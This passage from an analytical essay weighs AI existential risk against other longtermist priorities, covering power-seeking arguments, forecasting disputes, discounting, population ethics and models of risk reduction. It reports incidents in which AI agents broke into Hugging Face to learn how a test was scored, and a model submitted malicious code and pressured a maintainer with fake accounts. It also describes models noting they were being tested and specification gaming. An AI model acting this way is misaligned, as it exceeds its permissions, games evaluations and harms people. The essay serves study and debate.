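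MIRI bases its near certainty on four claims: AI won't stop at human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. For the first claim, it points to the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. And an AI that can improve its own design may then get better at making further improvements.

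If AI passes through the human range that quickly, people get little chance to learn from smaller failures. Soares expects only a narrow range of capability where a system could do enough damage to alarm governments but still be weak enough to stop. He also expects governments and companies to respond badly to whatever warnings they get, so humanity could fail at alignment even if it isn't extraordinarily hard.

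The claim that AI won't stop at human level has held up well. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

There is now some evidence about wrong goals as well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents crossed a boundary they were supposed to respect in pursuit of a goal their developers had not intended, much as MIRI would predict.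 But wanting to know how a test is scored is very different from having a goal with no place for humans. Near certainty also requires developers to keep failing to correct such behaviour as systems become more capable, and one incident can't establish that they will.

### The case for optimism

Older arguments for AI risk often involved a system that takes instructions too literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Optimists reply that today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing and understand that nobody wants this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) put Russell's case to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. It declined to infect anyone, on the grounds that the aim was to reduce suffering.

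Optimists also expect progress to be gradual enough for people to fix problems as they appear. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and imagines AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, with each failure followed by product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. People have held back from technologies before. Accidents helped to shrink the nuclear power industry in countries like the United States, and human cloning has not become routine. These corrections could still fail if capabilities rise too fast, if careful companies lose business to careless ones, or if AI systems behave well until misbehaving is worth the risk.

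A 2026 experiment counts against relying on models' understanding. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately. GPT-4o's sensible answer about cancer is therefore weak evidence of how a model acts when it has a task and the tools to carry it out. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off in the test, which makes the result less representative of ordinary use.

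Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, as optimists would hope. But their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

### Does being capable mean wanting power?

MIRI and Carlsmith both rely on a version of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will all find certain things useful, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. Thorstad thinks this idea conflates three claims. The first, which he accepts, is that power would help with many goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires the third, much stronger claim that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with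 many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

An AI system might have worse values than Thorstad. Researchers have trained systems that learned unintended behavior. One, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were simple, and that some misalignment isn't enough to make a system overthrow people. For example, a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but it won't seize power to make them drink it.

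Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) model an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V* is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, and R(*s*) is the reward it gets for being in *s* now. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Power is therefore the ability to do well in future across a range of possible goals. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among states. An agent that is shut down stays shut down, so under most of these shufflings it will do better by avoiding shutdown.

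Thorstad objects that an agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from having more options, so power in this sense needn't threaten anybody. He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. So, he argues, either the danger has an easy fix or counting options is a poor way to predict what an intelligent agent will do. He also objects that developers don't choose an agent's goals by randomly rearranging them. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person is decent by luck.

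These objections work well against the theorem, which is about a wide range of agents. They are less effective against Carlsmith's chain, which requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power. If companies run millions of AI agents, a rare disposition may be enough to start serious trouble, though the agents that have it would still have to defeat everyone else's. Thorstad's 2026 paper also tries only to show that an argument for danger fails, which doesn't establish that the danger is tiny. To support the 0.1% probability he gave in 2021 for safe AI being much harder to build, he would need positive evidence that safety is easy. The Hugging Face agents found unauthorized access useful and took it, so there are now real examples of capable agents pursuing power, but none comes near the degree of power-seeking that Thorstad says the argument requires.

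### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022, the XPT tested whether discussion between the two sides would close the gap, though one participant later complained that hardly any arguing took place in their group. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second project, which recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried experts. Participants read, forecast and debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

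Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention politicians and the public paid to AI after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement.

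The organisers also looked for questions with an answer by 2030 that would bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Otherwise, mostly different evidence would change the two groups' minds. The worried participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. The Hugging Face break-in is at least a small example of what the sceptics asked for. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, would not have changed either group's views much.

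Longer-range expectations explained more of the difference. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

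This helps explain why the groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Those figures may matter more to a longtermist than the ones for this century, since extinction in 2500 would destroy nearly as much of the future as extinction in 2050. But they also cover a halving of the population and very low wellbeing, which humanity could recover from, so they are not estimates of existential risk. A later danger leaves more time to prepare, so the sceptics' timetable gives less reason to put AI safety ahead of everything else today.

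### Causes, forecasts and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. The study used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and 2026. The models classified each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

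Most of the root disagreements were about causes (40%) or forecasts (26%), though these made up only 29% and 11% of the premises. Present facts made up 39% of the premises but 19% of the root disagreements, and values accounted for 11% of the root disagreements. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one.

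Koçak and colleagues analysed what guests were willing to say on one podcast. Language models did most of the reading, and two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers. The broad finding still fits the adversarial collaboration, whose participants also disagreed mainly about what AI would do. It may fit AI longtermists less well, because they also disagree about a question of values, namely whether a permanent AI takeover would be a catastrophe. That dispute may partly explain why the superforecasters gave Carlsmith's last step 40% and he gave it 95%.

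### Do forecasting records settle it?

If the sides can't persuade each other, one could trust whoever has forecast AI best. So far, the people who expected more progress have been more accurate. Todd, who is more bullish than most forecasters, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wild when it came out.

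Some forecasters were more accurate and predicted a year of AI progress fairly well, at least on the tests they were asked about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median prediction in one survey for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points.

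Superforecasters have since revised their views on the speed of AI more than experts have, but they remain more optimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work) in 2047, if it comes this century. The median expert said 2050. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

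Carlsmith's chain shows why a forecast of AI progress can be wrong without changing the risk estimate much. The superforecasters who answered his questions in 2023 already put the chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2070 at 80%. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their 1% risk estimate would have risen only to 1.25%. Their optimism came from the later steps, where they expected people to contain the damage, and a poor record of predicting benchmark scores is little direct evidence about those steps. But faster progress leaves companies and governments less time to notice and correct a failure, so someone who has underestimated the speed of AI progress should reconsider the later steps as well as the date they expect powerful AI to arrive.

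## How much should people who do not yet exist count?

Two longtermists can agree that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still value a reduction in that risk very differently, because nearly all the people in Bostrom's calculation do not exist yet. How much those people count depends on whether wellbeing matters less because it comes later, and on whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence. These questions are easy to confuse, but someone can think that a child alive in 3500 matters exactly as much as a child alive today and still think that nobody loses anything if there are no children in 3500.

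### Does it matter when people live?

Economists usually shrink future benefits by some percentage for every year of delay. Their standard formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, is

r = δ + ηg.

The discount rate r has two parts. The first, δ, is the rate of pure time preference, which gives the same pain or joy less weight merely because it happens later. The second, ηg, reflects economic growth (g) and how much less an extra pound benefits richer people (η). Longtermists object only to δ. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, recalls how much these parameters mattered in a dispute about climate policy. The economist William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year, while Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out.

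Small rates matter because they compound. At 1% a year, a million people living 1,500 years from now have a combined weight of

1,000,000 ÷ 1.01¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about a third of one person today. The same rate also puts a ceiling on the value of the whole future. If population and wellbeing stay constant, the weights of all future years add up to 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, so a billion years of civilisation would be worth a hundred years of the present one. No estimate of how long humanity might last could then make the far future overwhelmingly important.

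The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, calls discounting of this kind indefensible. He argues that the reasons people give for it concern factors other than time itself. Distant effects may be less certain, later people may be richer, and money invested now can pay for compensation later. These factors only roughly track time, so he wants to weigh each one directly. Distance in space also roughly tracks how closely people are connected to us, yet nobody proposes caring less about them by some percentage per yard. In his best-known example, a 5% discount rate makes one death next year matter more than a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding gives a figure nearer 300 million, and reaching a billion takes about 25 more years, but this correction barely weakens the example.

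Economists worry more about how much a zero discount rate would demand of people now. Nordhaus imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would lower world consumption by a tenth of one per cent forever, starting in about 2200. He calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, it would be worth cutting consumption per person from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year to prevent it. Parfit answers that if no generation owes its successors that much, the remedy is to limit how much each generation must sacrifice. A discount rate gets other cases wrong. It may favour preventing a small disaster soon over a large one later, even when preventing the large one would require no extra sacrifice.

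Ord wrote that philosophers are "nearly unanimous in rejecting" pure time preference. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, quotes the remark but defends the minority view. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles, who can disarm only one. The first would kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second would kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he asked would stop the first, a choice that requires discounting future deaths by only about 0.26% a year.

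Survey evidence on whether people discount future deaths is mixed. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents considered a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years "equally bad". But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2%. Lloyd thinks both answers can be right, because two deaths can be equally bad even if the duty to prevent the nearer one is stronger.

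### Special concern for those near to us

Mogensen defends a kind of discounting that Parfit considered only briefly. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and somewhat less about their grandchildren than their children. Each later generation is more distantly related to people alive now, so people alive now may care less about it without implying that its members have a lower moral status.

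This doesn't obviously help a donor choosing between bednets and AI safety, because a stranger in another country today is no more closely related to the donor than a stranger in the year 3000. Mogensen replies that some decisions are for everyone alive now to make together, and he mentions AI risk as an example. He imagines three people drowning: one child from each of two mothers, and a stranger. Together, the mothers can rescue two of them. Neither mother has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. Humanity as a whole might likewise have reason to favour the next generation, who are its children, over later ones.

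However, he thinks distant descendants should never count for less than living strangers do. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would make one person today worth 1,710 people then, which he considers excessive "clan loyalty". He suggests a minimum weight of 1/500, apart from any allowance for extinction. Even if every future person had that minimum weight, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety would fall from 100 lives per $100 to 0.2, still eight times their figure for bednets. Lloyd also thinks the weight has to level off somewhere above zero. So the most careful defences of discounting divide the value of the far future by a fixed number, which a large enough population can offset. The constant annual rates that economists use have no such minimum, and neither philosopher defends them.

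### When the future may never arrive

Ord sets pure time preference at zero but discounts for the chance that future people will never exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, its chance of lasting another 1,500 years is 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. A million people living then would therefore count as about 220,000 people in expectation. Pure time preference of 1% a year would reduce the same million to a third of a person.

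The size of the rate accounts for much of that difference, but the two kinds of discounting also mean different things. Under a discount for extinction risk, the million people's pains and pleasures count in full if those people come to exist. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a positive rate on grounds of risk, and finds that it tends to be lower than the rates that describe people's actual behaviour. People can also lower this kind of rate by making extinction less likely, which raises the expected number of future people. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to survive only about another thousand years, so a longtermist who expects the danger to last has a much smaller future to protect. People can accept or reject that forecast without changing their moral views.

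### The non-identity problem

The second question is harder, and longtermists are less settled on it. Parfit's work again supplies the central cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) retells one in which a woman has an illness that will leave any child she conceives now with a permanent disability. If she waits a few months, she will recover and have a healthy child. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait, but it is hard to say for whose sake. A child conceived later will come from a different egg and sperm and so be a different person, which means the child she would have had now gains nothing from her waiting.

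The non-identity problem applies to whole societies. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and then has a much lower quality of life. Conserving the resources would have changed when people had children and with whom, so eventually nobody alive in the poorer world would have existed if the community had conserved them. As long as their lives are worth living, using up the resources has made none of them worse off. A law delaying superintelligence by ten years would change who exists in much the same way.

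These cases are the main difficulty for person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway. A few centuries from now, there may be hardly anyone who would have existed whatever people do today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out one reply. Just before the choice, any particular future person has a tiny chance of existing under either policy, so the chances roughly cancel out. But if that person does come to exist, they will be better off under conservation, so their expected wellbeing is higher and depletion is worse for them. Other philosophers dispute the argument, and it doesn't cover cases like the sick woman's if the particular child could not have existed without the disability.

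Much of the total view's appeal is that it handles all these cases easily. Conservation and waiting both lead to more wellbeing, and on this view it makes no difference who has it.

### The repugnant conclusion

Adding up wellbeing regardless of who has it also means that enough additional people can make up for a lower quality of life. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, with a wellbeing of 100 each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a wellbeing of 1 each, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world as better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and most philosophers agree that it is repugnant.

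Rejecting the total view doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion, because Parfit also reached it through small steps that don't mention totals. His argument starts with ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 and adds another ten billion at 50, without affecting the first group. This doesn't seem to make the world worse, since the added people have lives well worth living. The next step puts all twenty billion at 80, which seems like an improvement because it raises the average from 75 to 80 and removes the inequality. Twenty billion people at 80 therefore seem better than ten billion at 100, and repeating the two steps leads to a vast population at 1.

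The obvious ways to avoid the repugnant conclusion have problems of their own. If only average wellbeing matters, then adding millions of tortured people to a world with one tortured person improves it, provided the newcomers suffer slightly less. Another option is to subtract a critical level, say 10, from each person's wellbeing before adding up the total. The two trillion people at 1 then contribute 2 trillion × (1 − 10), or minus 18 trillion, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. But fifty people at 5 contribute 50 × (5 − 10) = −250, while one person in agony at −100 contributes −100 − 10 = −110. On this view, it would be better to create the person in agony than fifty people who are glad to be alive.

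Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs rule out avoiding the repugnant conclusion without rejecting at least one other plausible principle. According to Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the problem faces anyone who thinks welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not only utilitarians. The repugnant conclusion therefore can't by itself refute the total view, though it is a good reason not to be certain of that view.

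### Making people happy, or making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson offered the best-known alternative, which is to favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and admits to sharing it. The case for it is clearest in everyday choices, such as Broome's example of a couple who could have a child with a good life but remain childless because they expect to be slightly happier that way. Most people would think that the child's good life gave the couple no reason to have the child, rather than a reason outweighed by their own happiness.

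Narveson's original argument was partly about language. People who don't exist "are not just a special kind of people", as Narveson (1967) puts it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, so nobody is waiting to benefit from being born. It is uncertain how widely people share the intuition that we have no reason to create someone just because that person would be happy. In one study, nearly three-quarters of participants did see such a reason, but Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid.

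Broome finds neutrality intuitive but rejects it. If adding Ann is neutral, a world in which she has a good life and a world in which she has an even better one are each exactly as good as a world without her, and so exactly as good as each other. But the world in which her life goes better is plainly better. A defender can say that worlds with and without Ann cannot be compared, rather than that they are equally good. Broome replies that neutrality then becomes "greedy", because adding people can cancel out a harm. A policy that harms people alive today might no longer count as worse overall if it also brings new people into existence.

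### The asymmetry

Hardly anyone is neutral about creating people who will suffer terribly. The view that there is a strong reason not to create miserable lives but none to create happy ones is called the asymmetry. Its critics, including MacAskill, ask how misery can count against creating someone if happiness doesn't count in favour.

Johann Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, has given what may be the best answer. He thinks our reasons to give people wellbeing depend on their existing. He compares this to promising, as he had in *'Making people happy, not making happy people'* (Frick 2014). You have a reason to keep a promise you make, and you shouldn't make one you can't keep, but you have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. Likewise, on his view, you shouldn't create a child whose life is bound to go badly, but the fact that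 a child would be happy is no reason to create one. Even critics such as Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider the theory more plausible than earlier attempts. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions, but says his theory is widely regarded as the best available defence of the asymmetry.

The asymmetry is harder to accept when applied to very large futures. Suppose that humanity will have 10¹⁴ descendants and that one in a thousand, or 10¹¹ people, will have a life worse than nothing. If those lives count against the future and the other 99.9% count for nothing, then letting humanity die out looks better than letting it continue, even if almost all of those descendants would have loved being alive. Most people who find the asymmetry attractive were thinking about whether to have a baby and didn't mean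 to accept this conclusion, but some longtermists who prioritize reducing suffering take conclusions like it seriously.

### If eight billion people die and no one follows

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. With today's population, the second war would kill about 80 million more people than the first, and on a strict person-affecting view that is roughly the difference between them. On the total view, the difference also includes everyone who would have descended from the survivors, at least 10¹⁴ people by Greaves and colleagues' cautious figures. The gap between the two wars is then thousands of times larger than the gap between peace and the first war.

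Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity lives on, many of them horribly and too early. The difference with extinction is that nobody survives them. People can think this matters without caring about adding happy lives. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, explores the idea that humanity itself has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain humanity.

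It helps to separate a violent extinction from a gentle one, in which everybody lives out a full life but has no children.

| View | What is lost if AI kills eight billion people and no one follows | What is lost in a gentle extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The rest of eight billion lives, plus all the happy lives that would have followed | Nearly as much |
| Person-affecting view | The rest of eight billion lives, with the pain and fear of losing them | Only what the last people miss or suffer |
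| The asymmetry | The same, but preventing future misery counts in extinction's favour | Possibly nothing, on balance |
| Humanity has final value | The rest of eight billion lives, and humanity itself | Humanity itself |

People who hold a person-affecting view still have reason to worry about AI killing everyone, because it would be the worst thing that has ever happened to people who exist. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result through contractualism, which asks what people could justify to one another. She argues that neither preventing future people from being born nor ending rational life and civilisation makes extinction wrong. The remaining reasons against it are the deaths, suffering and psychological trauma of existing people, which are enough to condemn an AI takeover that kills eight billion of them.

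But this view makes the case for AI safety depend much more on p(doom). Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% risk this century and supposed that $1 billion would cut it by 0.001 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁵ = 80,000 present lives in expectation, or 0.008 per $100, about a third as many as bednets save. If the risk is 10%, as Ord thought, and the money removes the same share of it, AI safety saves 0.8 lives per $100, 32 times as many as bednets. The two save equal numbers at a risk of roughly 0.3%. On the total view, AI safety does far better than bednets at either level of risk, because the size of the future population makes up for a low probability.

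Greaves and colleagues recommend that even people with person-affecting or asymmetric views work on the values of long-lasting AI systems. This recommendation fits the asymmetry well, since bad values could lead to an enormous number of miserable lives. It fits a strict person-affecting view less well, because the systems' values will affect who is born. The non-identity problem then returns, and a dull but bearable future would be worse for nobody in it. A person-affecting longtermist therefore needs a version of the view that compares how well off future people are, whoever they are. People who care mainly about those alive now may even want superintelligence sooner, if it could save people alive today from ageing and disease.

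### What leading longtermists believe, and how they act on it

Most leading longtermists are closer to the total view than to neutrality. In Appendix B of *The Precipice* (2020), Ord criticises person-affecting views, especially for how they deal with lives full of suffering. He doesn't consider population ethics solved, but thinks preventing extinction is imperative anyway. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues against neutrality and suggests acting as if there were a low but positive critical level. Critics often accept the total view for the sake of argument. Thorstad does so in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), but observes that neutrality might defeat arguments based on even astronomical numbers of future people, which he doubts most other moral objections could do alone.

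Since no view escapes trouble, some longtermists treat moral views as they treat forecasts. They give each one a probability, work out how good an action would be if it were true, and add up the results:

expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each view × value of the action on that view).

Suppose someone is 99% sure of the person-affecting view and gives the total view 1%. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points is worth 80,000 lives on the first view and about a billion on the second, again with 10¹⁴ future people. Weighting each figure by the person's confidence in that view gives a total of about ten million lives, nearly all of it from the view they think is almost certainly false. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord found that as populations grow, this method tends to favour the total view or a critical-level view,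 even for people who doubt them.

That result should make people suspicious of the method as well as of neutrality. The method assumes that a life has the same value on both views, even though the views disagree about what has value. It also favours whichever view involves the largest numbers, so an asymmetric view that counts trillions of future miseries could dominate the calculation just as easily, in favour of extinction. Bostrom and Ord have both worked on an alternative, a "moral parliament", in which imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to its probability and bargain over what to do. Someone using it might spend most of a budget on people alive now and some of it on the far future.

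Bostrom also gave a simpler argument in 2013 that needs no exchange rate between views. He argued that people who are unsure what is valuable should keep humanity alive and able to learn, so that later generations can act on a better answer. Someone who is unsure about neutrality can accept this, since extinction is permanent and a surviving humanity can still have children later. The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects the survivors to live under a locked-in regime, where nobody could act on the better answer even if they found it.

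## How much is it worth to reduce the risk in this century?

Bostrom's calculation counts all the lives Earth could support for a billion years as the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, but most of those people will exist only if humanity also survives every later danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this greatly reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe now, and that believing the risk is very high can weaken the case for reducing it. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, so longtermists can't answer him by defending their ethics.

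### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord devised and summarised in an appendix to *The Precipice*. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, that humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out in each century, and that nothing of value comes afterwards. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

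At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected future after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The cut is therefore worth

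(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century, and eliminating this century's risk is worth one century. A 10% cut is ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%, but the survivors can expect a future only a tenth as long.

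The result is worse for pessimists if the reduction is measured in percentage points. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20% and half if it is 2%.

A century of human life is still worth a lot. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI. If AI were the only danger, the Simple Model would value that at a hundredth of a century, or 100 million lives with ten billion people per century. That is 10 lives per $100, which is a tenth of Greaves and MacAskill's own figure but 400 times what bednets achieve. Whether bednets come out ahead under the model therefore depends on how much risk the money removes, which nobody knows. The two would tie if $1 billion removed one part in 40,000 of the risk.

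Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are worth more than this one. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%. Growth therefore raises the value of the cut far more for optimists, who think the risk is low, than for pessimists. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk starts at 20%, cutting it by 10% in this and every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century.

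But growth might not be so gradual. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) argued that this century may be worth less than a billionth of a later one, judging by how little of the Sun's energy people use now, and that civilisation could expand to use far more of it very quickly. If this happened soon enough, surviving this century would be extremely valuable even if the risk stayed at 20% per century.

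### If the danger is temporary

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves and haven't yet learned to limit its use. Ord also expects the next few centuries to test whether humanity can protect itself. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now and will become very low if humanity gets through this period.

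Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after it. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, still raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but survival is now worth v/0.0001, or 10,000 centuries including this one. The cut is worth 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries, 2,000 times as much as before.

If the danger lasts for N centuries and the risk then falls to s, the cut is worth

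f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries and never exceeds f × v. The second part is the benefit afterwards, which shrinks quickly as N grows because humanity has to survive all the dangerous centuries to receive it. The table gives the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20%.

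| How long the danger lasts | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person's risk of dying. Someone who faces a 20% risk of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive it, should spend heavily on getting through the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

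Even 200 centuries is far below the 200,000 that Bostrom's multiplication would give (two percentage points of his ten million centuries). Reaching that figure would require the later risk to fall to about one in ten million per century and stay there. The astronomical numbers therefore depend on a very safe future as well as a very long one. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines a case, based on the time of perils, for prioritising existential risk.

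If the time of perils is short, pessimism again strengthens the case for reducing risk. Suppose it lasts one century and risk then falls to 0.01% per century. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 200 centuries if that risk is 20%, but only 10 if it is 1%. A commenter on Thorstad's post calculated that, at Ord's risk of one in six, the time of perils would have to last less than 600 years for pessimism to strengthen the case.

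### Why the risk might fall

Ord thinks humanity is in danger because its power has grown faster than its wisdom, which suggests that it could become safer by becoming wiser. He hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people don't change much. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. Some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so if their governments began to care equally about everyone instead of only their own citizens, they would care about at most twenty times as many people. He doubts that this could reduce risk by the factor of thousands that pessimists need. But unity could also reduce risk in other ways. If rival countries stopped racing to build superintelligence, for instance, they might remove most of the danger from that race without caring any more about foreigners than they do now.

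Economic growth might also pay for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they have reason to spend a larger share of their income on protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled this with the formula

risk = δ × Cᵋ × H⁻ᵝ,

where C is consumption, H is the output of the safety sector, and δ, ε and β are constants. He proved that, under a range of conditions, a society that divides its resources optimally will eventually drive the risk towards zero, fast enough to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years. The risk may first rise for several centuries.

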